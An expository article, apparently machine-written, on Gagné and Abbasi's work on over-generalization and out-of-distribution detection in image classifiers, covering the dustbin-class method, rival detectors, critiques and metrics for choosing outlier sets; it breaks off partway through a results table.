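# Christian Gagné on over-generalization and out-of-distribution detection in deep networks

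## Over-generalization, and how Gagné and Abbasi came to study it

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and most neural networks that do this can only answer with a class from that list. A network trained on handwritten digits will therefore label a photograph of a dog as a digit, often assigning that digit a high probability. This is called over-generalization, and detecting such foreign inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Christian Gagné and his doctoral student Mahdieh Abbasi worked on both at Université Laval in Quebec between 2017 and 2020, partly with Arezoo Rajabi and Rakesh Bobba of Oregon State University.

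Gagné has been a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Laval since 2008. He is the founding director of its Institute Intelligence and Data, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and is an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. On his personal web page, *Christian Gagné*, he lists the robustness and generalization of deep networks among his interests. The papers he wrote with Abbasi are the source for his views on reliable machine learning. One of them, *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018), describes reducing misclassifications as critical for secure and dependable systems, "particularly in hostile environments".

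Abbasi did her doctorate at Laval between 2015 and 2020, with Denis Laurendeau as co-supervisor. In her thesis, *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2020), she sets out to build networks that are accurate on their own task and reliable on unusual inputs. Her example is a machine that reads the digits on cheques. If it can mistake a non-digit for a digit, someone can get an illegitimate transfer accepted as legitimate. She wants the machine to reject such inputs and pass them to a person.

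### From scores to confidence

A classifier with K classes ends in a layer of K numbers, one score z for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

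The probabilities add up to one whatever the scores are, and they depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So if an input matches every class badly, the division cancels out how low the scores are overall. The probabilities only rank the known classes against each other, and no output stands for "none of these".

Training does not fix this. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the correct class of a labelled example, and every labelled example belongs to one of the K classes. The loss has no term for any other input, so the network's behaviour on other inputs is a by-product of the weights that happened to fit the training data.

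Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried rejecting any answer whose probability fell below a threshold. They found that this helps only somewhat, because only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities. The method would work if a foreign input left the network undecided, with a probability near 1/K for every class, but they argue that an input from an unknown class need not produce an uncertain prediction.

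### What counts as over-generalization

An in-distribution input is of the kind the classifier was trained to sort, such as a new handwritten digit for a digit classifier. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, called "out-distribution" in the early Laval papers, belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. In her thesis, Abbasi does not count familiar classes in an unfamiliar style as OOD. For example, photographed house numbers are not OOD for a network trained on handwritten digits, because they are still digits.

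A classifier over-generalizes when it assigns every possible input to a known class, including inputs from regions where it had no training data. *Controlling Over-generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018) describes this as partitioning the entire input space into the known classes, even though the task may concern only a small portion of that space. For images, that portion is tiny. There are about 10^1888 possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in that format, has 60,000 training images.

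Read literally, this definition makes over-generalization true of every plain network, meaning one with only the original classes, so no experiment could show otherwise. The open question is how confident the network is when it assigns a foreign input to a class. The Laval papers use the term both for assigning a foreign input to a class at all and for doing so with high confidence. The second sense is the one that matters in practice, since a low-confidence answer at least gives a warning.

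Over-generalization is different from overfitting. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same classes, whereas a network that over-generalizes can still score above 99% on those new examples.

Poor calibration is closer to over-generalization, and the literature sometimes treats the two as the same. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers normally check this on in-distribution inputs. A digit classifier could be perfectly calibrated on digits and still give 95% confidence to a printed letter. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, distinguish the two problems and cite earlier evidence that good calibration methods for the original task do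 not carry over to OOD detection. Abbasi uses "uncalibrated" for both.

When a digit classifier labels a sloppy 4 as a 9, it makes an ordinary error. The correct label was available, and more training digits might have led the network to choose it. No number of extra digits will let it label a printed G correctly, because G is not one of its classes.

### Two crescents, printed letters and small photographs

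Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with "two moons", a toy dataset of points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A small network learns a curve that winds between the crescents and separates them well. The curve also extends across the rest of the plane, where there are no data, so even a point far from both crescents gets the label of whichever side it falls on. Abbasi and Gagné call such decisions "totally arbitrary" and contrast them with how well deep networks do in regions that the training data cover thinly.

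In the same paper, Abbasi and Gagné report tests of two image classifiers. The first, a network with three convolutional layers, got 99.5% of MNIST test digits right. It classified images from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters from A to J, as digits with an average confidence of about 86%. The second, a 16-layer network called VGG-16, had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 90.5% test accuracy. Its average confidence was about 91% on images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes. Abbasi and Gagné had first removed the groups of CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, such as vehicles and medium-sized mammals, so the network was not simply recognizing a familiar kind of object.

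Each of these averages comes from a single network, and the paper does not give the networks' confidence on their own test images for comparison. In the August 2018 paper by Abbasi and colleagues, plain networks gave more than 50% confidence to a known class for 93% of the printed letters and 97% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the averages are not due to a few extreme cases.

Hein and colleagues supply the missing comparison, with somewhat milder numbers. Their plain digit network had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters, against 0.99 on digits. Their CIFAR-10 network had 0.76 on CIFAR-100, against 0.95 on its own test images. The set-ups differ in that Hein and colleagues used handwritten letters, a different design of photograph classifier, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that itself reduces overconfidence. Still, the gap between familiar and foreign inputs is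 real, and a confidence threshold can use it to reject some foreign inputs, though how many depends on the task. A threshold that accepts 95% of digits also accepts 37% of the letters, and one that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts about 72% of CIFAR-100 images.

### Where the idea came from

Before Gagné and Abbasi studied the problem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had evolved images to exploit it in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They started from random images, mutated them, and kept any mutant to which the network gave a higher probability for some class than it gave the current best image for that class. Within 50 generations, they had images that no person would take for digits but that a digit-recognition network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

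Nguyen and colleagues suspected overfitting, since MNIST is small, and repeated the experiment on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel noise, the median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes still yielded images above 99%. With regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. More data therefore made the network harder to fool but did not remove the fault. Overfitting may still have played some part, because the dog and cat classes, which are plentiful in that dataset, resisted best. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the larger supply of such images or to the competition among many similar classes for the same probability.

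Their images also suggest that "arbitrary" is the wrong word, because a network still responds to learned features away from its training data, and different networks can respond alike. Images classified as the digit 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and one classified as a baseball had red stitching on white. Some images also fooled a second network with a different architecture.

Bendale and Boult treated the fooling images as part of a wider problem, open-set recognition, in which a deployed system must reject classes that were absent from its training. They blamed the "closed nature" of softmax. They also separated known unknowns, uninteresting classes that a developer can collect and train on as "other", from unknown unknowns, which nobody can collect in full. This distinction matters for the Laval group's later remedy, an extra output class trained on examples of foreign inputs.

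Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, described the same fault under the name "overgeneralization". In Spigler's example, a linear classifier trained only on the digits 0 and 6 classifies a 9 as a 6, because the 9 falls on that side of the line. Abbasi and Gagné used the word in February 2018 without citing Spigler. In their August 2018 paper, Abbasi and colleagues cited Spigler, along with Bendale and Boult, for the general observation that networks divide the whole input space among known classes. Gagné and Abbasi connected over-generalization to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error.

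### Why confidence grows far from the data

The Laval papers described over-generalization without deriving it. Hein and colleagues proved it in December 2018 for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

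Take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α, so that αx moves outward along a straight line. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the line cannot keep leaving and re-entering them, and beyond some point it stays in one region for good. There, each class score changes at its own constant rate as α grows. If class k has the highest rate, its confidence is

1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(cₗ − α·gₗ))

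where the sum runs over the other classes, gₗ is the amount by which the rate of class k exceeds that of class l, and cₗ is a constant. Every gₗ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence climbs towards 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction. It assumes only that no two classes have the same linear coefficients within a region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

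Temperature scaling, a common calibration fix that divides all the scores by a fixed number, only delays the rise in confidence. The theorem also applies to networks with an extra output class. Such a network still becomes certain of some class far from the training data, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will be the extra one.

The theorem also shows that softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Radial basis function networks use the same softmax, but their scores fade with distance from the training points, and Hein and colleagues show that they assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

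The theorem applies directly to the two-moons network, whose inputs can lie anywhere in the plane. It applies less directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and the line soon leaves that range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a plain network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, and most of the results were no longer valid images. After they brought the pixel values back into range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the images with the MNIST network and 99.9% with the CIFAR-10 network.

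Printed letters are not far away in this sense, because they are valid images made of strokes, much as digits are. The theorem therefore does not explain the 86%. Abbasi and Gagné explain it instead by suggesting that the plain network places OOD images very near the images of its known classes in its last convolutional layer. Their evidence is a set of three-dimensional projections of that layer, which make this explanation plausible but do not measure the distances.

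### The papers from 2017 to 2020

- **2017:** *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, a workshop paper by Abbasi and Gagné, combines networks that each handle a subset of the classes.
- **February 2018:** Abbasi and Gagné introduce the extra class, trained on natural OOD images.
- **April 2018:** Abbasi and colleagues, now with Oregon State, add blends of two in-distribution images to its training set.
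- **August 2018:** Abbasi and colleagues put over-generalization at the centre and take up the choice of OOD training set.
- **2019:** *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, a workshop paper that grew into a 2020 paper at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, proposes ways to measure that choice.
- **2020:** *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble of Specialized Deep Neural Networks*, winner of the best paper award at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence, returns to the 2017 ensemble.
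- **2020:** Abbasi brings these strands together in her thesis and applies the extra class to object detection.

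## A dustbin class for inputs that belong to no known class

Gagné, Abbasi and their colleagues tackled over-generalization by giving the network an extra output for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. They call this output the dustbin class.

The augmented network outputs K+1 scores instead of K. To train it, Abbasi and colleagues collect a set of outliers, label them all as class K+1 and add them to the ordinary training examples. They train all layers jointly, using the usual cross-entropy loss. A known example x with correct class y contributes −log p(y|x) to the loss, and an outlier contributes −log p(K+1|x). After training, the network picks the most probable of its K+1 classes and rejects the input if that class is K+1, the dustbin.

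Training every layer matters because it changes the feature space, where a network without a dustbin class may place inputs from outside the known classes close to known ones. The augmented network has to learn features that separate the two, and Abbasi and colleagues hope that it will then also assign unfamiliar kinds of outlier to the dustbin class.

In their April 2018 paper, Abbasi and colleagues warn that a very large dustbin class raises the error on normal inputs, while a small one does little to protect the network. They settled on a dustbin class that enlarged the training set by 50%.

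### Thresholds and low-confidence training

The simplest alternative is a confidence threshold on a plain network, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the standard baseline, called maximum softmax probability. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax records the average activations for each known class, models how far training examples stray from that average, and moves probability to an "unknown" class when an input strays unusually far. Both methods work on a trained network, so they can't separate an outlier from normal inputs if the network gives them the same features.

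Another approach uses outliers in training but adds no class. The network learns to spread its probability evenly over the K known classes for outliers, so with ten classes the target is 0.1 for each. The developer chooses a weight λ for the loss on outliers, and at test time the network rejects inputs for which its confidence falls below a threshold. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2017) trained this way on artificial outliers from a generator network. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead used large collections of real images or text and called the method outlier exposure.

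### Three rates and no threshold

Abbasi and colleagues score their networks with three rates. Accuracy is the share of inputs that get their correct label, the rejection rate is the share that goes to the dustbin, and the error rate is the share that gets a wrong label. An OOD input has no correct label, so the network should reject it. Rejecting a normal input is worse than labeling it correctly but better than labeling it wrongly.

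They call the method threshold-free because nobody has to pick a cut-off. They think it is hard to find one that rejects many kinds of OOD input without also rejecting normal inputs. They therefore regard ROC curves, which plot a detector's hits against its false alarms at every threshold, as irrelevant to their network. Having no threshold is convenient, but it gives the user only one trade-off between missing OOD inputs and rejecting normal ones. A user who wants a different trade-off can still put a threshold on the dustbin class's probability.

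### The experiments of August 2018

Abbasi and colleagues trained three augmented networks, each on 50,000 normal images:

- **Digits:** LeNet, a small convolutional network, learned MNIST. Its dustbin class held 10,000 NotMNIST letters and 15,000 blends of two digits.
- **Ten kinds of object:** VGG-16 learned CIFAR-10. Its dustbin class held 15,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, from classes unlike CIFAR-10's, and 15,000 blends.
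- **A hundred kinds of object:** ResNet-164, a much deeper network, learned CIFAR-100. Its dustbin class held 15,000 pictures from TinyImageNet, a shrunken version of the large photograph collection ImageNet, and 15,000 blends.

They then tested the networks on OOD sets of the kind used in training and on unseen ones, including SVHN (photographed house numbers), LSUN (photographs of scenes) and Omniglot (handwritten characters). The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each method rejected.

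| Known classes | OOD test set | In training? | Dustbin class | OpenMax | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | yes | 99.98 | 73.71 | 100 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | no | 100 | 99.64 | 100 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | no | 100 | 90.35 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | yes | 96.21 | 63.01 | 22.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | no | 92.29 | 45.37 | 25.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | no | 87.49 | 59.00 | 64.19 |
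| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | no | 84.80 | 68.34 | 72.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | yes | 98.35 | 67.30 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | no | 99.99 | 73.23 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | no | 16.25 | 62.40 | did not converge |

The CIFAR-10 rows are the best evidence for the method. Abbasi and colleagues set the thresholds of the two rival methods to accept 90% of normal images, and the augmented network accepted about 91%, so the comparison is nearly even. The augmented network outperformed both rivals on all three unseen sets by at least 12 points.

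The last row shows a clear failure. Abbasi and colleagues write that their network outperforms the threshold methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but with CIFAR-100 as the known classes it rejected only 16.25% of the house numbers, against 62.40% for OpenMax. It also assigned 67.75% of them to a known class with more than 50% confidence, not much better than the plain network's 81.19%. OpenMax had a small advantage because the augmented network accepted about 95% of normal images rather than 90%, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points. The blended images don't explain the failure either, because a network trained without them rejected only 23.61%.

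The method also lowers accuracy on normal inputs. On CIFAR-10 test images, the network sent 8.74% to the dustbin class. Compared with the plain network, accuracy fell from 90.53% to 86.65% and errors fell from 9.47% to 4.61%. Wrong answers fell by slightly more than correct ones, 4.86 percentage points against 3.88. This trade-off suits a system that can pass hard cases to a person much better than one that must always answer.

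A network trained with only natural outliers in its dustbin class reached 88.58% accuracy, so about half of the lost accuracy came from the blends. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.52% to 73.37% and the error rate fell from 24.48% to 21.61%. On digits, the network lost almost no accuracy and rejected 0.08% of images.

Abbasi and colleagues do not compare this trade-off with the obvious alternative of rejecting the plain network's least confident 8.74% of answers. That would probably have removed many errors too, so the lower error rate on normal images is weaker evidence for the dustbin class than the results on OOD images.

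### What the extra output estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what such a class computes, under the name "background class". Suppose that a training input comes from the known classes with probability p(i) and from the outlier set with probability p(o). A network that minimizes the loss perfectly then gives the dustbin the probability

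p(K+1|x) = p(x|o)·p(o) / [p(x|i)·p(i) + p(x|o)·p(o)]

This is the probability that x came from the outlier set rather than from the known classes. It is the best possible detection score if future OOD inputs come from the same source as the outliers. For inputs from other sources, it only measures whether x looks more like the outliers than the normal data. The house numbers may well have looked more like CIFAR-100 than TinyImageNet.

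The remaining probability, p(i|x) = 1 − p(K+1|x), goes to the known classes in the proportions an ideal plain classifier would give them. If m is the largest of those proportions, the most probable known class gets m·p(i|x).

The formula also shows that the method still has a threshold. The network chooses the dustbin when 1 − p(i|x) is greater than m·p(i|x), or equivalently when p(i|x) is below 1/(1+m). This cut-off is 0.5 if the class is certain (m = 1) and rises to 0.67 if two classes are equally likely (m = 0.5). Ambiguous inputs therefore face a higher cut-off, which may be why the plain network had misclassified so many of the rejected CIFAR-10 photographs. A larger dustbin class also raises p(o), which lowers p(i|x) for every input. "Threshold-free" is best understood to mean that the developer sets the threshold in advance, through the make-up of the training set.

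Outlier exposure is closely related to the dustbin class. Its ideal confidence is p(i|x)·(m − 1/K) + 1/K, which combines the same two quantities, p(i|x) and m, in a slightly different way.

These results describe an ideal network, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained real ones, using the same architecture, schedule and outliers (photographs from the large OpenImages collection) for each method. They tested two scores for the network with the extra class: the dustbin's probability and the highest probability of any known class. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images, so lower is better.

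| Known classes and OOD test set | Plain network | Outlier exposure | Extra class, dustbin's probability | Extra class, highest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of seven sets | 53.01 | 15.20 | 18.83 | 16.52 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 60.43 | 54.05 | 72.00 | 55.16 |
| CIFAR-100, average of six sets | 67.57 | 35.03 | 31.14 | 33.32 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 75.50 | 47.36 | 11.58 | 37.06 |
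| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 80.55 | 84.64 | 93.94 | 84.50 |

On average, the extra class and outlier exposure perform equally well, and both are far better than a plain network. But the averages include noise images, which are easy to reject. When the OOD images are small photographs of other objects, as when one CIFAR dataset supplies the known classes and the other supplies the OOD images, the outlier training helps little or does harm. A detector that uses only the dustbin's probability is worse than a plain network. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability as the safest score when the kind of OOD input is unknown.

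### Can a network learn "none of these"?

The case for an explicit dustbin class depends on a few premises. A plain network has no output for a foreign input. Thresholds can't fix this if the network's features don't separate foreign inputs from normal ones, so the network needs outliers during training. Training on the outliers a developer can collect must also teach the network to reject kinds of input that nobody collected.

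Few people dispute the premise about the missing output, but whether the premise about features holds depends on the network. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested detectors that use no outlier training. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is chance. On images of novel classes, plain maximum softmax probability reached 67% with a ResNet-50 and 91% with a vision transformer, a newer design. Networks with better features therefore have less need of a dustbin class, at least for novel classes. The same detectors were much less reliable on other kinds of unusual input, such as synthetic images.

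Most of the disagreement is over the last premise, that rejection carries over to new kinds of outlier. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, assume that it does not, and that learning a reliable "None" class "is not a viable strategy for practical applications". Their reasons are that it is unclear whether "none" should cover all possible images or only natural ones, that a finite sample can't capture the class's diversity, and that a model that did capture it would have to be far more complex.

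They tested a classifier similar to a K+1 network by training it to tell a normal dataset from one outlier dataset and then showing it a third. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the two datasets it was trained on and averaged 68% on the third, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone who tests a detector only on the kind of outlier it trained on will therefore overrate it. The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) prevents this by drawing training and test outliers from separate groups.

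The 68% is not conclusive for the dustbin class, because Shafaei and colleagues used one outlier dataset at a time. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a separate detector of this sort, using the much more varied OpenImages as outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it accepted only 23% of OOD images on average. How varied the outliers are seems to matter a great deal.

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) replied most directly to the sceptics in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They used the same K+1 design, calling the extra class an abstention class, with 100,000 varied small images as outliers and a threshold on the extra output. They measured the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal images the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the scene collection Places365 as the OOD set,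 the rate was 0.22%, against a published 17.3% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 and LSUN, it was 9.27% against 57.5%. The method also beat outlier exposure in most of the comparisons on text.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods under identical training, so these wide margins are probably due more to the training set-up than to the extra class. House numbers were again the hard case with CIFAR-100. The abstention class had 40.46% false alarms there, about the same as outlier exposure, with a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs. With that much variation, bad luck may have contributed to the 16.25% of 2018, which came from a single network.

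Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, object to the usual practice of training on one dataset and treating another as OOD. Datasets also differ in colour, texture and the way people collected them, so a detector can score well by picking up these differences without recognizing that the object is new. The paper's examples include SVHN, LSUN and TinyImageNet, which Abbasi and colleagues used to test their CIFAR-10 network.

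Ahmed and Courville support this with a deliberately crude detector from an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019). It uses only the statistics of single pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it reached an average precision of 99% on resized TinyImageNet and almost 100% on resized LSUN. They then held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested whether the detector could pick out its images from those of the other nine. Average precision fell to 11%, about what guessing would give.

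This objection seriously weakens the 2018 results, because the augmented network may have relied on such shortcuts and high rejection rates on these sets can't rule that out. Abbasi and colleagues did test on CIFAR-100, which is a closer match to CIFAR-10, but they had trained the dustbin on the same CIFAR-100 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested with CIFAR-100 as an unseen set and found that the extra class helped little or not at all. On this evidence, a dustbin class trained on broad outliers works well on inputs that look different from the normal data but poorly on new objects that look similar.

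### OOD detection in 2025 and 2026

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) broadly criticize the threshold methods. They argue that a classifier trained only on known classes can measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but that neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a standard detector based on feature distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Larger models and more data help, but even with a very large pre-trained vision model, they found errors in their tests that no detector based on its features could remove.

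This supports the original reason for a dustbin class. Li and colleagues call an added class the most natural way to resolve the mismatch, but they doubt that it works in practice. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Two classes make a very narrow outlier set, so the experiment is weak evidence about broad ones, but the result matches what Bitterwolf and colleagues found with the two CIFAR collections.

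Li and colleagues also report a drawback of outlier exposure that the three rates would not show. It improved detection on most of their tests for new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in an altered style. A network trained to give low confidence to unusual inputs may also give low confidence to familiar classes in an unusual style, such as a cartoon cat.

Outlier training is still used as a baseline for new methods to beat, and recent work repeats older reservations about it. According to *BootOOD* (2025), it can perform strongly but may miss OOD inputs close to the known classes and may lower normal accuracy. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises much the same objection as Ahmed and Courville, that these detectors tend to overfit the differences between datasets. Good outliers can also be hard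 to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from sound, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but faults are rare. Such problems are one reason many researchers prefer methods that need no outliers and work on a trained network, such as *GAFD-CC* (2025).

Other researchers are trying to fix outlier exposure. *AOE* (2026) drops the requirement that the network spread its probability evenly over all classes for every outlier. This improves detection, though less so when the outliers are very unlike the known classes. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used harder images, with 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers. Ordinary outlier exposure had a false-positive rate of 69% at the usual setting, where a detector accepts 95% of normal images. The proposed variant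 reduced this to 64%, but also lowered AUROC from 86% to 81%.

The explicit reject class is still used, but in a narrower role. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photographs of plant diseases, includes one as "an upper bound of sorts" on what a detector can achieve when the developer already knows the OOD inputs and has labelled examples of them. That condition is hard to meet, but some applications come close, such as a cheque reader that often receives the same kinds of stray mark.

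## Which outliers to train the dustbin class on

How well a dustbin class works depends heavily on the outliers it learns from. For an appendix to their August 2018 paper, Abbasi and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 twice without blended images, once with house numbers from SVHN in the dustbin class and once with CIFAR-100 photographs. They ran the same kind of comparison on ResNet-164, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The table gives the percentage of test images each network rejected.

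| Known classes | Dustbin trained on | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.94 | 0 | 3.82 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.44 | 85.72 | 95.30 | 65.00 | 5.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0 | 100 | – | 28.76 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 23.61 | 100 | – | 97.37 | 0.93 |

The network whose dustbin class was trained on house numbers rejected house numbers and almost nothing else. It assigned 92.71% of the LSUN scenes to a CIFAR-10 class with more than 50% confidence. The network that used CIFAR-100 instead rejected most images from all three unseen sets, but it also rejected more of the normal images.

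### The histogram test

Abbasi and colleagues wanted to tell good outlier sets from bad ones before training a dustbin class. Their first method was to run each candidate set through a plain network, count how many outliers it assigned to each known class, and plot the counts as a histogram. They preferred sets that spread evenly across the classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified most SVHN images into only five of its ten classes, but spread CIFAR-100 images more evenly. For CIFAR-100 classes, TinyImageNet spread more evenly than LSUN. In both comparisons, training with the more evenly spread set produced the better network.

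The two-moons data show why an even spread might help. In *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, slides for a 2020 conference, Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2020) test four points that lie outside both crescent-shaped classes. A plain network assigns all four to a known class with at least 97.9% confidence. When the training outliers surround only part of one crescent, the network rejects one point but assigns the other three to a known class with at least 99.7% confidence. When the outliers closely surround both crescents, it rejects all four.

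### The ideal set and the protective set

A histogram leaves the judgement to the eye. Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, the paper behind those slides, began by defining the best possible choice. Suppose there are B candidate outlier sets, and a developer trains a network with a dustbin class on the known data plus candidate b. Let L be the share of examples the network gets wrong, where an outlier counts as wrong unless the network rejects it. The best candidate minimizes

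|L(known, training) − L(known, new)| + Σⱼ |L(outliers b, training) − L(outliers j, new)|

where the sum runs over all B kinds of outlier. The first term is the gap between the network's error on normal training inputs and on new ones. The sum adds up the gaps between its error on the outliers it trained on and on every other kind. If the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the training errors are close to zero and the criterion amounts to low error on everything new. Without that condition it can go wrong, because a network that never rejected anything would have no gap between one kind of outlier and another.

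Applying the criterion means training B networks and testing each on every candidate set. Abbasi and colleagues did this for six candidates to check their less compute-intensive method, but doing it for hundreds would take a great deal of computation.

They conjecture that a "protective" set, one that lies close around the examples of all the known classes in feature space, satisfies the criterion. They reason that a network that rejects everything just outside the known classes should also reject whatever lies further out. This is plausible but unproven. Hein and colleagues showed that a network assigns inputs far from its training data to some class with high confidence, and nothing guarantees that this class is the dustbin.

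### Three measures of protection

Abbasi and colleagues propose three measures, all of which need only one plain network trained on the known classes. Softmax-based entropy turns the histogram into a number. If pₖ is the share of outliers that the plain network assigns to class k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Outliers score log 10 = 2.30 if the network assigns them evenly to ten classes, log 5 = 1.61 if it assigns them evenly to five, and 0 if it assigns them all to one. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, SVHN scored 1.54, about the same as an even spread over five classes, and CIFAR-100 scored 2.16, close to an even spread over nine. Despite its name, the measure counts only the predicted class for each outlier and ignores the softmax confidence.

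For the coverage ratio, the developer lists each outlier's k nearest known examples in feature space. A known example counts as covered if it appears on at least one list:

R = (known examples on at least one list) / N

where N is the number of known examples. Take five known examples and three outliers, with k = 2. If the outliers' lists are {1,2}, {1,2} and {2,3}, they cover examples 1, 2 and 3, so R = 3/5. The second outlier adds nothing, because it has the same neighbours as the first. Abbasi and colleagues used k = 4 and up to 10,000 examples of each kind. They compared outlier sets of equal size, which matters because adding outliers can only raise the coverage.

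Every outlier has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so coverage does not measure closeness. The coverage distance does. It is the average distance between the outliers and the known examples on their lists:

D = (sum of all listed distances) / (k·M)

where M is the number of outliers. In the example there are six distances, and if they are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, then D = 2.

A protective outlier set needs both high entropy and high coverage. For example, with ten known classes of 1,000 examples each, outliers that form one tight clump beside each class could reach an entropy of 2.30. But if all the outliers in a clump had the same four neighbours, the set would cover only 40 of the 10,000 examples, or 0.4%. Outliers that covered every example of three classes and none of the other seven would reach 30% coverage, more than any candidate set achieved for CIFAR-10, while leaving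 those seven unprotected. Something similar happened in the sound experiments, where recordings of spoken commands covered 27% of the known examples but had an entropy of only 0.65, equivalent to an even spread over about two of the ten classes.

If two sets are equally good on entropy and coverage, Abbasi and colleagues prefer the one with the smaller distance.

### Results on images and sounds

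The 2019 experiments used two image datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and UrbanSound, a collection of city noises in ten classes. For the image tasks, the candidate outliers were Gaussian noise and other image collections, including a set of scenes called iSUN. For UrbanSound, they were spoken commands, environmental sounds, acoustic scenes and white noise. The table compares plain networks with networks trained on the natural sets that Abbasi and colleagues picked as least and most protective. All figures are percentages.

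| Known classes | Outlier set | Accuracy | Normal inputs rejected | Normal inputs misclassified | OOD inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | none | 95.53 | – | 4.47 | – |
| SVHN | iSUN (least protective) | 95.11 | 0 | 4.89 | 47.23 |
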